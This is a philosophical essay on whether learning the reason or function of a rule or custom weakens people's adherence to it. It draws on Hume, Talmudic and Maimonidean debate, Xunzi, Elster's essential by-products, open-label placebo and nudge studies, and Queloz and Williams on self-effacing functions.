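Some critics think Hume's theory has a deeper problem, which would make knowledge of the origin of justice dangerous to honest people too. Gauthier (1992), in *Artificial Virtues and the Sensible Knave*, begins with promises. Hume says that an action can be a duty only if people have some motive for it besides the sense of duty, and that they have no such motive for keeping promises. It seems to follow that keeping a promise is never a duty, and that people do it only because they mistakenly believe it is. The same reasoning would apply to property. Anyone who discovered the mistake would then lose the motive that depended on it.

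In *Hume's Noble Lie*, Baron (1982) argues that Hume's account makes sense only if people are just because they misconceive the true value of justice. She points out that "artifice" can mean trickery as well as skill. In a passage that Queloz quotes, Rachel Cohon describes artificial virtues as a prosthesis that society invents for people's natural deficiencies, and says society then conceals that it made them. But concealing a practice's origin does not necessarily leave people mistaken about it. People can respect property without having any belief about where the practice came from, and in that case they have no false belief for knowledge of its origin to correct.

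Queloz answers the charge of error from Hume's text. Hume says that people have "naturally" no real or universal motive to be just, and he added "naturally" by hand to his printed edition. On this reading, Hume denied only that people have the motive before conventions exist. Once conventions exist, self-interest supplies a first motive, and sympathy later supplies a second that does not depend on self-interest. This seems the better reading, since it allows Hume to be consistent without supposing that he hid his real opinion. Gauthier himself goes on to propose a reading on which the obligation from interest is genuine. He thinks the knave then poses an objection to Hume's theory, because interest and the rules can diverge. He takes the knave's message to be that human society "lacks any moral foundation".

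In her reply, Annette Baier objects that an honest person has a different psychology from the knave, so it is in her true interest to go on abhorring secret dishonesty. This is convincing up to a point, because if cheating would make her miserable, she has a reason not to cheat, even if reasons depend on a person's desires. Dorsey describes this view of reasons as the standard reading of Hume, and notes that it makes it hard to show that the knave has any reason to be just. But Baier's reply assumes that the honest person still has her feelings. Anyone explaining a custom needs to know whether those feelings last once she learns where they came from.

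### The rule and the single case

Hume does not say that learning a theory made the knave dishonest, and Queloz supposes that upbringing and public opinion never gave him the usual feelings. If so, understanding the function of justice only helped him see when cheating was safe. An honest woman who learns the theory is closer to the ordinary follower of a custom. Suppose a rich and unpleasant client has overpaid her and will never notice. She now knows that people came to condemn injustice because it generally does harm, and that, in Hume's words, the rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". She has good reason to want people to follow the rule, and to teach it to her children. But none of this gives her reason to think that keeping this overpayment would do any harm, and she may decide that her unease is only a side effect of a useful habit.

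Someone who knows that a rule is a convention still has a general motive to support it, but she may lose her motive to obey it on a particular occasion. She could reason that people judge badly when they stand to gain, and that a habit of honesty is worth little if she suspends it whenever a theft looks harmless. This is a good reason to distrust her judgment, but it will not stop her if she is sure of the case in front of her. Her dislike of cheating might stop her, since it does not depend on calculating the consequences.

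Many customs are less exposed to this problem than property, because people cannot break them secretly. A neighbor knows that a mourning family may notice if she doesn't visit, so concern for her reputation may bring her there even if she no longer feels obliged to go. But nobody is likely to notice whether a mourner has kept the ban on bathing, so he will keep it only if he cares about it himself.

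## When knowing the reason for a rule invites exceptions

Hume's knave makes exceptions to a rule whose purpose he understands, and people who sincerely want to keep a rule may do the same. Jewish scholars have discussed this danger for well over a thousand years while debating whether to seek reasons for the commandments of the Torah, the five books of Moses.

### Solomon's exceptions

Deuteronomy allows the Israelites to appoint a king, but he must not keep many horses or send people back to Egypt to get more, and he must not have many wives, "lest his heart go astray". In a Talmud passage that Sefaria's *Morality and Mitzvot* reprints, Rabbi Yitzḥak asks why God did not reveal the reasons for the commandments. He answers that God revealed the reasons for two, and the greatest man in the world, Solomon, failed in both. Solomon said he would take many wives and not turn away, but when he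 was old they turned his heart to other gods. He said he would keep many horses and not return to Egypt, but chariots were soon coming up from Egypt. The English translation adds a conclusion that is not in the Hebrew, that people who do not know the reasons will not rely on their own wisdom to decide that a commandment is inapplicable.

Solomon accepted the reason, which in the Talmud's terms had to be true because God gave it. If the only danger in having many wives is apostasy, a king who is certain to stay faithful to God may as well have them. But Solomon misjudged himself in a case where he stood to gain. The exception then damaged the judgment he was relying on, since a man whose heart has turned to other gods is unlikely to notice the change. In a parallel tradition in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud*, he admits to three things in which he "got the better of the law".

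Some rabbis let the reason for a rule change the rule. Torah In Motion's *Sanhedrin 21* describes a dispute, just before the Solomon passage, about a rule limiting the king to eighteen wives. Rabbi Yehudah allowed him more as long as they did not lead him astray. Rabbi Shimon kept the limit however pious the women were, and also forbade the king to marry even one woman who would lead him astray. A king who married one such woman would be within the limit but still be led astray. So a person who knows the reason for a rule may also see that she should do more than the rule literally requires.

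### How a true reason can produce wrong exceptions

A person who knows the reason for a rule can argue for an exception whenever the reason seems not to apply. If she always judged correctly, she would do better than someone who simply obeys. But she will sometimes be wrong, particularly when an exception would suit her, and will then break the rule when it matters. This can happen even if the explanation is true and she still wants what the rule protects just as much.

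How good a person's judgment must be to make exceptions worthwhile depends on how often real exceptions occur and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a rule covers a hundred occasions, and its reason holds on ninety of them. Breaking the rule on one of those ninety does five units of harm. On each of the other ten, obeying it causes pointless trouble equal to one unit of harm. A person who always obeys causes ten units of harm. A person who judges each case and is wrong 5 percent of the time will, on average, break the rule wrongly 4.5 times and obey it needlessly 0.5 times, causing 22.5 + 0.5 = 23 units of harm.

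In general, if her error rate is *e*, she loses 450*e* + 10*e* = 460*e* units. This equals the ten units lost through obedience when *e* is 1/46, or about 2.2 percent. Above that rate, blanket obedience wins, so even a person who judges correctly 97 times in 100 would do better to obey without thinking about it. If *q* is the share of occasions that are real exceptions, *c* the cost of obeying needlessly and *h* the harm of a wrong breach, the break-even error rate is

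*e*\* = *qc* / (*qc* + (1 − *q*)*h*).

If both mistakes do equal harm, the threshold is the share of real exceptions, here 10 percent. If half of all occasions were real exceptions and a wrong breach still did five times the harm, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent. The case for blanket obedience is therefore strongest when exceptions are rare and wrong breaches do serious harm. Mourning visits may be such a case. An unnecessary visit usually takes up little more than an evening, but a missed one may leave a widow alone at the worst time, and neighbors cannot easily tell who is lonely.

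The calculation assumes that she errs equally often in both directions. A cautious person who never broke the rule wrongly, but recognized only half of the real exceptions, would lose five units and do better than someone who always obeyed. A person who judges in her own favor would do much worse, because nearly all the losses come from breaking the rule wrongly.

It also assumes that people who do not know the reason always obey. Suppose instead that a man ignores the rule on ten of the hundred occasions, whenever he doesn't feel like keeping it. On average, he loses 45 units by ignoring it on nine occasions that matter, and nine more by obeying needlessly on nine of the real exceptions. If he learned the reason and then judged with a 5 percent error rate, his losses would fall from 54 units to 23. In this example, the explanation that makes an obedient person do worse helps a careless one.

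### Maimonides

Maimonides knew the Solomon passage and still held that every commandment has a reason. In the *Guide for the Perplexed* (Friedländer's translation, 1904 edition), he answers people who would rather the commandments had none. They think a useful law looks like something a human could have devised, whereas a useless one could only have come from God. Maimonides calls this a disease of the soul and objects that it would make humans, who act for a purpose, more perfect than their creator. He also cites the promise in Deuteronomy that other nations will hear Israel's statutes and call its people wise, and asks why anyone would admire people for following rules that did no good. In his view, each of the 613 commandments improves people's opinions, their morals or their conduct in society.

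That argument concerns reverence for the law, and does not help with exceptions. Three chapters later, Maimonides holds that the law is designed for the usual case and disregards the harm it may do to a particular person, just as natural forces are generally beneficial but sometimes injure someone. Doctors adapt a treatment to the patient, but a law that varied in this way would leave every precept indefinite. So a person may not break a commandment just because she has proved that the reason for it does not hold in her case. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Is the Torah Suited to Everyone?*, this short chapter has caused controversy to this day. One medieval commentator, Moses Narboni, held that the high court could amend the law as times and circumstances required. This would allow exceptions, but the court would decide on them rather than the person who stands to gain.

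Maimonides also held that the reason for a law need not explain its details. He thought that sacrifices had a great and evident use, but that nobody could say why one offering should be a lamb and another a ram, or why there should be seven lambs and not eight. The law had to specify some animal and some number, and people would have asked the same question about any other choice. This is a useful reply to someone who learns what a custom is for and decides that its details are optional. Even if the details have no purpose of their own, it does not follow that each person can choose different ones.

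Maimonides also separated the reason for a law from the follower's motive. In his *Eight Chapters*, he discusses a rabbi's advice that a person should say he would like to eat meat with milk but his father in heaven has forbidden it, rather than say he has no wish to eat it. Maimonides restricts this advice to ceremonial laws, since a good person has no wish to murder or steal. Someone who abstains because God forbids the food still has that motive on a day when the law's benefit seems to be missing.

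Elsewhere, Maimonides agreed with Rabbi Yitzḥak. In his enumeration of the commandments, he writes that if even Solomon thought he could do the forbidden act and escape the harm, ordinary people would certainly reason the same way about every commandment, until nothing was left of the Torah. God therefore concealed the reasons. Maimonides wrote the *Guide* for educated readers whom philosophy had unsettled, so he could consistently tell them things he would not have told everyone. But Solomon is a strange example for this policy, since he was wiser than any of those readers. Lorberbaum, in *Two Concepts of Gezerat Ha-Katuv*, observes a similar tension in Maimonides's law code, which calls the laws of purity a scriptural decree that human intellect cannot decide and immediately offers a rationale for them.

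### The dietary laws

Maimonides thought that the foods the Torah forbids are unwholesome. The fifteenth-century commentator Isaac Abravanel disagreed. In the paraphrase on Abravanel's World of Torah, he points out that gentiles eat these foods and are quite strong, and that the Torah's list leaves out many animals far more dangerous than rabbits, camels and pigs. Even if Maimonides's explanation were true, it would give people a reason to stop keeping the law once they could make the food safe. His historical explanations had the same weakness. As *The Meaning of the Mitzvot according to Rabbi S.R. Hirsch* notes, he explained many commandments as opposing the idolatrous practices of their time, and a reader might conclude that those commandments were no longer needed.

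In 1885 a group of American Reform rabbis meeting in Pittsburgh drew a conclusion of this sort. Reform Judaism adapts Jewish practice to modern life. Their declaration, printed in full in the American Jewish Archives' *The Pittsburgh Platform*, describes the laws of Moses as a system for training the Jewish people for its mission while it lived as a nation in Palestine. The rabbis accepted only the moral laws as still binding. They held that the laws on diet, priestly purity and dress arose under the influence of ideas now entirely foreign, failed to give modern Jews a sense of priestly holiness, and were "apt rather to obstruct than to further modern spiritual elevation". They did not mention health. The new organization of Reform rabbis adopted the whole platform in 1889, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

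Half a century earlier, the German rabbi Samson Raphael Hirsch had partly blamed Maimonides for this way of thinking. In *The Nineteen Letters of Ben Uziel*, he credits Maimonides with preserving practical Judaism but complains that Maimonides turned the commandments into ladders to knowledge, rules of health and defenses against passing errors. People who believed they already had the knowledge then "thought themselves absolved" from the practice. Others reacted by rejecting philosophy altogether. Hirsch adds in a footnote that nobody should give weight to a commandment's supposed reason when deciding what to do, because it is only a conjecture.

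Hirsch nevertheless gave reasons of his own, which Isidor Grunfeld describes in his introduction to Hirsch's *Horeb* (1962). In Hirsch's view, the dietary laws restrain physical appetite, and holiness consists in a will that stays free in the face of strong urges. The Pittsburgh rabbis believed the same laws had nearly the opposite effect, and neither side had measured it. Unlike Maimonides, Hirsch started with a commandment in all its practical detail and asked what idea would account for the whole of it, so fewer details could turn out to be unnecessary. Grunfeld thought that young Jews had to know why they observed the laws, but that their observance must not depend on finding the reasons acceptable.

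It is hard to tell from this history whether explanations caused anyone to give up the dietary laws. Maimonides died in 1204, and for centuries afterwards readers of the *Guide* lived in communities that kept the laws. The large decline in observance came after European states had begun to grant Jews civil rights, when many Jews had new reasons to eat with their neighbors and their communities had less power over those who did. Some people may have stopped observing first and found the explanation afterwards. The Pittsburgh declaration records what a group of rabbis thought, but not when their congregants began to eat pork. Maimonides and Hirsch both studied the reasons closely and remained observant, so knowing the reasons does not always end observance. The Pittsburgh rabbis relied on an explanation under which the laws had a purpose that could expire, but it is impossible to say whether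 they would have kept the laws without it.

### Xunzi on mourning

The Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who lived in China in the third century BCE, explained rituals by their effects on people and society but still wanted people to perform them exactly. He did not think the sacrifice for rain brought rain, and wrote that it rains afterward just as it sometimes rains when nobody has sacrificed. In his view, educated people regard the ceremony as a fitting form, while common people regard it as dealing with spirits.

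Xunzi's *Discourse on Ritual* explains the mourning that a son owed to a dead parent, which was called three years' mourning but ended in the twenty-fifth month. Xunzi thought that grief needs an outward form and a limit. Some people would forget by evening a parent who had died that morning, and if everyone followed them, people could not live together without disorder. To a devoted son, the twenty-five months pass like a galloping horse glimpsed through a crack in a wall, and if he had his way he would never stop mourning. The ancient kings therefore set a period between these extremes for everyone, and Xunzi insisted that nobody should lengthen or shorten it.

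Unlike most such explanations, this one accounts for the rule's exactness. If the rite exists to make the callous mourn longer and the devoted mourn less, a mourner who adjusts it to his own feelings defeats its purpose. He is also a poor judge of his own case, because the feelings he would consult are the ones the rite is there to correct. Solomon was similarly a poor judge of whether his wives would lead him astray. Xunzi elsewhere compares ritual to the markers that show people where a river is too deep to cross. Knowing what the markers are for gives a traveler no reason to ignore them unless he also knows how deep the river is.

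Xunzi also had reason to explain the rites because Mozi, the founder of a rival school, had already attacked them for their effects. Mozi argued that lavish funerals and long mourning made the state poorer and kept people from their work, and silence about the rites' function would not have answered him. Hirsch was in a similar position, since he wrote when Reformers had already begun to question the laws. In terms of the numerical example, both men had readers who might soon make exceptions anyway, and giving such readers a good reason can reduce the number of wrong exceptions.

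Xunzi wrote that sages understand the sacrifices to the dead, while common people take them as established custom and believe they are serving ghosts. Most people who performed the rites would therefore have had no explanation from which to derive exceptions. His argument would protect some customs better than others. It suits a rite meant to give everyone the same measure, but if mourning visits only relieve loneliness, a neighbor who comes on the wrong day or forgets the set phrase has still fulfilled the custom's purpose.

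## Elster on states that cannot be brought about on purpose

A person who learns what a custom does for its followers may begin to follow it for that effect. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, argued that people cannot achieve some effects by aiming at them. If a custom's function is such an effect, people who follow the custom to get it may lose the benefit even while they keep up the custom.

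### Essential by-products

Elster (1981), in *States that are Essentially by-products*, described psychological and social states that "can only come about as the by-product of actions undertaken for other ends". For example, a man who tries hard to fall asleep keeps himself awake by the effort, and usually falls asleep only when his mind has moved to something else. Someone who tries to be spontaneous fails because he is watching himself. A guest who tells a story to impress the other guests will probably fail if they notice her motive.

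Elster claims that nobody can bring about such a state intelligently and intentionally, though someone may still reach it by luck. An insomniac may exhaust himself by trying to sleep and fall asleep as a result, but not in the way he planned.

The attempts fail for different reasons. Elster mentions the wish to be well known as an anonymous donor to charities, which is contradictory. Sleeping on demand involves no contradiction, but the insomniac can't do it because of how human bodies work, and a pill may solve his problem. The guest fails because the others know her motive. If she hides it well enough, she may impress them after all.

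### Two fallacies

Elster returned to the subject in a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983). Many essential by-products are worth having, so people are tempted to aim at them even though the attempt is bound to fail. Elster calls this the moral fallacy of by-products. The intellectual fallacy is to explain the presence of such a state by inferring that somebody acted to produce it, when its presence is a sign that nobody did.

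Both errors are easy to make about customs. Suppose a village holds an annual festival to honor a saint, and the villagers feel united afterward. A visitor who concludes that they hold the festival to feel united commits the intellectual fallacy. If the mayor of the visitor's town then stages a festival only to unite the residents, they may have nothing to celebrate except themselves. The mayor commits the moral fallacy, at least if unity of this kind really is an essential by-product.

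A functional explanation need not involve the intellectual fallacy, since latent functions are by definition unintended. Elster objected that many functional explanations leave out the process that keeps a practice going. Brian Barry agreed in a London Review of Books review of *Sour Grapes* and another of Elster's books.

### Juries, Chartists and chess players

Elster's main political example comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, who traveled in the United States in the early 1830s. In "Trial by Jury Considered as a Political Institution," a section of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville wrote that he did not know whether juries were useful to litigants, but was certain that they were highly beneficial to the jurors. He thought jurors learned the law from the lawyers, the judge and even the passions of the parties. He attributed Americans' practical intelligence and political good sense mainly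 to their long use of juries in civil cases.

Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, connects this with a tradition, running from John Stuart Mill to the political theorist Carole Pateman, in which the main point of politics is to educate and transform its participants. Elster does not deny that participation has these benefits, but he argues that they are essential by-products and would disappear if people made them the main purpose of taking part. Political work can be very satisfying, but only if it has a serious purpose beyond that satisfaction.

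Elster illustrates this with a remark by the historian E. P. Thompson. Asked whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any effect, Thompson replied that this was not really the point. He said the rally gave people self-respect, and that Chartism, the movement for a wider franchise in nineteenth-century Britain, had been "terribly good for the Chartists" although they never got their Charter. Elster answers that the Chartists themselves would never have said this. They gained self-respect, he argues, because they struggled seriously for the Charter and thought they might win it. He makes a similar point about a chess player who claims to play for the elegance of the game and not to win. Only winning can be elegant, so a player who does not care about winning cannot achieve elegance either.

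Elster extends the point from what participants aim at to what people may say in public. Tocqueville could coherently praise American juries for educating jurors because he was assessing them from a distance and after the fact. But Elster thinks the makers of a constitution cannot coherently argue beforehand for an institution on the ground that it will educate those who take part. They may secretly have this aim, but keeping it secret would conflict with the publicity requirement, the demand that moral principles be ones that could be openly taught to everyone they bind.

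Elster, in *Publicity and Secrecy in Jury Proceedings*, repeats that nobody can publicly defend the jury system with Tocqueville's claim, whether or not the claim is correct. In a footnote, he says only that jurors' motivation "might suffer" if they heard that the main reason for preferring them to professional judges was the effect on their own characters. Yet Dzur (2010), in *Democracy's "Free School"*, describes contemporary defenders who do argue this way, drawing on Tocqueville and regretting the decline of the jury because jury service contributes to political socialization and civic motivation. Their argument is not self-contradictory, but it could do harm if jurors heard it and took less care over their verdicts. Experiments would be needed to find out whether jurors would react that way.

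### Knowing about an effect and aiming at it

Elster's argument concerns people who aim at an effect, but people can recognize an effect without aiming at it, as with Merton's functions. For example, a woman who has read Tocqueville may look forward to learning from jury duty, yet give her whole attention during the trial to whether the defendant signed the contract. Elster's argument does not imply that she will learn less than a juror who is unaware of the effect.

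Barry's example is someone who does a kindness to get a glow of self-approval, which comes only to people who act for some other reason. A person can know that kindness makes her feel good and still act for the sake of the person she is helping. If knowing this prevented the glow, few adults would ever feel it.

Barry goes further in his reply about juries. Elster had written that the effect on jurors "would be spoilt" if they thought their own civic spirit was the main purpose of the proceedings. Barry accepts that jurors must take seriously the obligation to reach a correct verdict. But he thinks a juror can consistently believe that the main reason to concentrate on the verdict is that she will get the educational benefit only if she does. On his view, she can even aim at the benefit and still get it, as long as she pursues it by way of the verdict.

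Barry is right that this is possible, but the motive looks fragile. Suppose that after four days the juror has learned all she is likely to learn, and the other eleven want to convict a man she thinks may be innocent. If she has been attending to the evidence to educate herself, she now has little reason to hold out, whereas concern for the defendant would give her as much reason as before. The two motives support the same behavior for most of the trial, until that behavior becomes unpleasant.

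The effect also depends on what else jurors infer from the explanation. Jurors told that jury service educates citizens would have no reason to think their verdict unimportant. But if a court told them that education was the main purpose, they might suspect that the verdict was a pretext and that a judge would quietly correct any serious mistake. People seldom work hard on a decision they believe does not count. In that case, their belief about the verdict would reduce their effort, and the court could prevent this by making clear that the verdict is final and that a man's liberty depends on it.

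Elster's thesis therefore threatens a custom only if the custom's function is a state that people cannot reach by aiming at it, and if knowing the function leads them to aim at it instead of their earlier goal. Queloz calls a function self-effacing if a practice serves it only as long as people do not engage in the practice for the sake of that function. Mourning visits meet the first condition only in part. A neighbor who sets out to relieve a widow's loneliness can succeed, so that effect is not an essential by-product. But visitors may also come away feeling that they belong to a community, and a man who visits in order to get this feeling may fail because he keeps waiting for it.

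### Indirect methods

Elster considered the objection that people can produce these states indirectly. A person who cannot fall asleep by trying can take a pill or read a dull book. If these methods work, the claim that nobody can bring about such states on purpose is too strong and holds only for direct effort.

Elster and Barry disagree about how much such methods can achieve. Elster imagines someone who travels to Calcutta to understand his duty to humanity emotionally, and not only intellectually. He doubts that such a self-centered person could be affected by what he saw. Barry replies that the traveler is doing, more dramatically, what everyone does when they seek out or avoid an upsetting experience. He says it is "just false" that knowing what we are up to spoils the effect.

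Barry's view seems more plausible for most travelers. The suffering in front of a man can hold his attention whatever his reason for coming. Elster would be right about a man who kept checking whether he was moved yet. The outcome depends on where his attention goes during the visit, which his reason for buying the ticket does not determine. Similarly, an insomniac can go to bed in order to sleep as long as he does not lie there monitoring his progress.

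Elster himself relies on an indirect process elsewhere in *The Market and the Forum*. He discusses a theory he associates with Jürgen Habermas, that public debate makes citizens less selfish. On this theory, people who argue in public have to appeal to the common good even if they do not care about it, and over time they come to care. Pascal argued something similar about religious belief, that a person ends up with the preferences he began by faking. Elster is largely sympathetic to the theory, but he treats it as a psychological claim that could be false. If it is true, people may become public-spirited through debate even when they understand that it has this effect on them.

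Indirect methods are more awkward when the state is a belief. A man who deliberately lives among believers until he shares their faith has reason to distrust it if he remembers how he came by it, whereas a woman who joined a choir to become less shy has no similar reason to distrust her confidence. So knowing how a custom works is more likely to undermine it if the custom sustains a religious belief than if it sustains a skill or an affection.

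People who want to impress others can use a different indirect method, faking the indifference that others admire. This works until the others find out. They need to keep their own motive secret, and a general explanation of the custom would endanger them only by making everyone more suspicious.

### Placebos given openly

Elster argued mainly from examples. Medical researchers have tested a similar assumption. Many doctors believed that a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, could help only a patient who believed it was a real drug. In an open-label trial, researchers tell patients that the treatment is a placebo.

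Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, gave openly labeled placebo pills to patients with irritable bowel syndrome and compared them with patients who had the same contact with the staff but no pills. Those who took the pills reported significantly more improvement. The researchers concluded that placebo effects do not require "intentional ignorance". But besides disclosing that the pills were placebos, they had described what scientists know about placebo effects, encouraged patients to suspend disbelief and expect some benefit, and told them to take the pills regularly.

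Locher, Frey Nascimento and colleagues (2017), in *Is the rationale more important than deception?*, tested how much that explanation matters. They randomly assigned 160 healthy volunteers to four groups. One group had no treatment, and the other three had an inert cream applied before a heat pain test. The researchers deceived one of these three groups about the cream and told the other two it was a placebo. They gave only one of those two a rationale, which, according to BMJ's *Shortcuts* (2018), explained that placebos are powerful and effective for pain.

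The four groups did not differ in how much heat they could tolerate. But at the limit of their tolerance, people who had heard a rationale, honest or deceptive, rated the pain as less intense (by 0.43 of a standard deviation) and less unpleasant (by 0.49) than people who had used the open placebo without a rationale. These are small to moderate effects. The honest rationale and the deception did not differ significantly, but this is limited evidence that they worked equally well, because an experiment with forty people in each group would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in ten.

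Kube (2019), in *Deceptive and nondeceptive placebos to reduce pain*, found almost the reverse. Pain tolerance rose more in all three placebo groups than in the untreated group. The deceived participants also reported much less pain, but the two open-placebo groups did not. Kube describes the participants with open placebos as "reluctant to report" any relief, which could mean either that they felt none or that they hesitated to credit a cream they knew to be inert. Together, the two experiments make it doubtful that a placebo works just as well when people know what it is.

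Trials with patients have had somewhat better results. *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging* (2024) compares an openly inert injection with usual care. After treatment, the patients who had the injection reported 0.61 points less pain on an eleven-point scale. Pain fell by at least 30 percent in 20 of the 44 injection patients followed up, against 18 of 47 with usual care. The benefit was not significant over the full one-year follow-up.

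*Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent meta-analysis, covering 60 randomized trials and 4,648 participants. It also summarizes earlier reviews, which found moderate to large effects in patients. One found that open placebos worked better with a persuasive rationale, though on limited data. That review also found that patients did better on open placebos than on no treatment or a waiting list, but no better than on their usual treatment. Another found that in healthy people the rationale influenced objective outcomes but did not clearly influence what participants reported, whereas Locher and colleagues had found the opposite.

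Patients who know they have received a placebo also know they are not in the control group, and patients in the control group may be disappointed. No design can entirely remove this weakness from these trials. Fendel and colleagues had to relax the usual standard for risk of bias because every trial would otherwise have counted as high risk. Half of the trials lasted a week or less, so they provide little evidence about whether an effect would survive years of knowing how it arises.

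Despite these limits, the trials are evidence against the view that understanding an effect always destroys it. The patients knew that the pill was inert, and they took it precisely because they wanted to feel better. How the researchers explained the placebo also seems to have been part of the treatment. Hearing about placebo effects gives patients a reason to think a cream might work, which they would not get from hearing only that it contains nothing. Someone who explains a custom faces a similar choice. Listeners could easily respond differently to "it only makes people feel better" and "it reliably makes people feel better," even though both may describe the same finding.

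### Defaults that people know about

A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing the price. A common nudge is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Critics object that defaults work only because people do not notice them.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records what treatment a patient would want if she became too ill to tell her doctors. The default favored prolonging life on some forms and comfort on others. The researchers told some participants about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced choices in both cases.

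The decision in that experiment had no consequences for the participants. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) used a default in a laboratory experiment to encourage contributions to reducing carbon emissions. The default raised contributions, and telling participants about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly change the effect.

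Defaults probably survive disclosure because some people keep them to save effort and others take them as recommendations. Learning this does not make it easier to choose something else or show that the recommendation is bad. Many people follow customs for similar reasons. A man who covers the mirrors because his family has always done so may hear a full explanation of the practice's function and still cover them next time, because he has no particular wish to think of an alternative.

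### Self-affirmation and choice

The clearest evidence that knowledge can weaken an effect comes from research on self-affirmation. In a typical experiment, people write for a few minutes about a value important to them, such as friendship or religion. They then tend to respond less defensively to information that threatens their view of themselves.

*Affirmed Yet Unaware* (Sherman, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) reports three studies on whether people notice this influence and what happens if they do. Most participants did not notice it, and those who reported noticing it showed smaller effects. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also varied what people knew. In one study they told some participants that the exercise was designed to raise self-esteem, and in another that it might be linked to how people evaluate threatening information. Both disclosures weakened the effect.

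A person who knows that she is supposed to feel better about herself may start checking whether she does, as the traveler in Calcutta might, and stop thinking about friendship. She may also resent the suggestion that she needs the help. The first explanation would apply to anyone who knew what the exercise was for, and the second mainly to people who had it imposed on them.

Silverman, Logel and Cohen (2013), in *Self-Affirmation as a Deliberate Coping Strategy*, obtained results that favor the second. Their participants knew about the benefits of self-affirmation, and it still helped those who had a choice about whether to do it. So people can apparently use self-affirmation deliberately, knowing what it does, if they regard it as something they have decided to do.

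This research calls for more caution than the work on defaults, because self-affirmation does not always work. Hanselman, Rozek and colleagues (2017) repeated a large school experiment that had found lasting benefits, using the same setting and procedures. They found no effect, and could rule out any benefit larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. If the basic effect appears in some studies and not in others for unknown reasons, it is hard to be confident that choice explains why it appeared in one group and not another.

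### Rituals without belief

In *Rituals Alleviate Grieving for Loved Ones, Lovers, and Lotteries*, Norton and Gino (2014) studied rituals, which are closer to customs. People who recalled a death or the end of a relationship reported less grief if they also recalled a ritual they had performed afterwards. Norton and Gino also held a lottery for $200, after which some of the losers drew a picture of their feelings, sprinkled salt on it, tore it up and counted silently to ten five times. They reported less grief than losers who had not performed this ritual. People who said they did not believe in rituals benefited as much as those who did. Norton and Gino attributed the benefit to a feeling of control.

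This result is encouraging for someone who has stopped believing that the soul of the dead remains in the house during shiva. But not believing in a ritual is different from knowing how it works, and the skeptics in the experiment had not been told beforehand that tearing up the drawing would restore their sense of control. Losing a lottery is also a much smaller misfortune than losing a parent, and a ritual that researchers have just invented has no community behind it. Journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over concerns about their data, though she denies wrongdoing, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

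### When choosing the practice makes a difference

Choice cannot be the general explanation of why some effects survive disclosure. Participants in the experiments on defaults did not choose their default, and it influenced them anyway. Patients in the placebo trials had volunteered, but so had Kube's healthy participants, and open placebos did not reduce the pain those participants reported. Choice seems more likely to matter when an explanation makes people feel that someone is managing them. For example, a student may take a self-esteem exercise as a comment on her self-esteem if her teacher assigns it, but not if she picks it herself.

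Adults can decide whether to continue the customs they grew up with, and they may hear the same explanation of a custom in very different circumstances. A daughter who asks her rabbi why people sit shiva, and decides to sit for her father partly because she thinks it will help her, resembles the participants who chose self-affirmation. Her brother, whose relatives tell him that he must sit for his mental health, resembles the participants who had the exercise imposed on them. It is reasonable to expect the week to help her more than him, though the evidence comes from a few laboratory writing exercises.

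Elster would have distrusted the daughter's motive, since she has taken up the custom for what it will do for her. But once the week begins, the callers ask about her father, and she has to answer them. If she spends those hours talking about him, it may not matter much that she came for comfort. Such a motive is riskier when a custom gives people less to attend to, or leaves them alone to wonder whether it is working.

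## Practices that work only if they are not followed for their function

If a man keeps his promises only when he thinks some good will come of it, his promises are not much use. People ask for a promise so that they can rely on him when his plans change, which is when he is most likely to decide that keeping his word would do no good. Elster's insomniac stays awake because he tries to sleep, whereas this man can aim at the benefits of promising and sometimes get them. But those benefits depend on what other people can expect of him, and his reason for keeping promises makes him unreliable.

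Queloz (2018), in *Williams’s Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, sets out four conditions that make a function self-effacing.

1. The practice makes a useful difference to the lives of the people who engage in it.
2. They engage in it from motives that do not depend on its being useful in the case at hand.
3. It would be unstable or ineffective if their motives did depend on this.
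4. They have the independent motives because the practice needs them.

Eating sweet fruit fails the third condition. People eat fruit because they like the taste, and they may like the taste because fruit is good for them. But if they stopped liking it, they could still eat it for their health. The fourth condition rules out practices that people follow for reasons other than their function only because someone taught them to and they never noticed the function.

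People can set out to secure a self-effacing function, unlike an essential by-product. Parents may bring up their children to be honest because honest communities do better, and they succeed if the children come to care about honesty. The children could not get the same benefit by being honest only when it seemed useful.

### Why a group needs people who value the truth

Queloz developed the idea from Williams's last book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Williams imagined a small society whose members share a language but have no writing or elaborate technology. The society is a simplified model for working out what truthfulness does for people. He did not offer it as a picture of early humans, and held that it need not even be possible. Its members need to know about nearby dangers and opportunities, and since nobody can be everywhere, they do better if they pool what they know. Williams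 thought this required two dispositions: accuracy, the care people take to get their beliefs right, and sincerity, their readiness to pass those beliefs on honestly.

Accuracy partly benefits the person who has it, but sincerity mostly benefits other people. A woman who finds a tree full of ripe fruit gains when her neighbors tell her where they saw a leopard, but she also gains by keeping the tree secret. If everyone considered only their own gain, they would share only information they lost nothing by sharing. So the group needs members who value truthfulness for its own sake and who are, in Williams's phrase, "bloody-minded rather than benefit-minded" about it.

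To value truthfulness in this way, people have to connect it with other things they care about; seeing that it would be useful to value it is not enough. The ancient Greeks made sense of it through honor and shame, and people in other periods have connected it with equality, self-respect and freedom from manipulation. Williams concluded that something is an intrinsic good if people need, or nearly need, to treat it as one for basic human purposes and can coherently do so. He thought these conditions were sufficient but not necessary.

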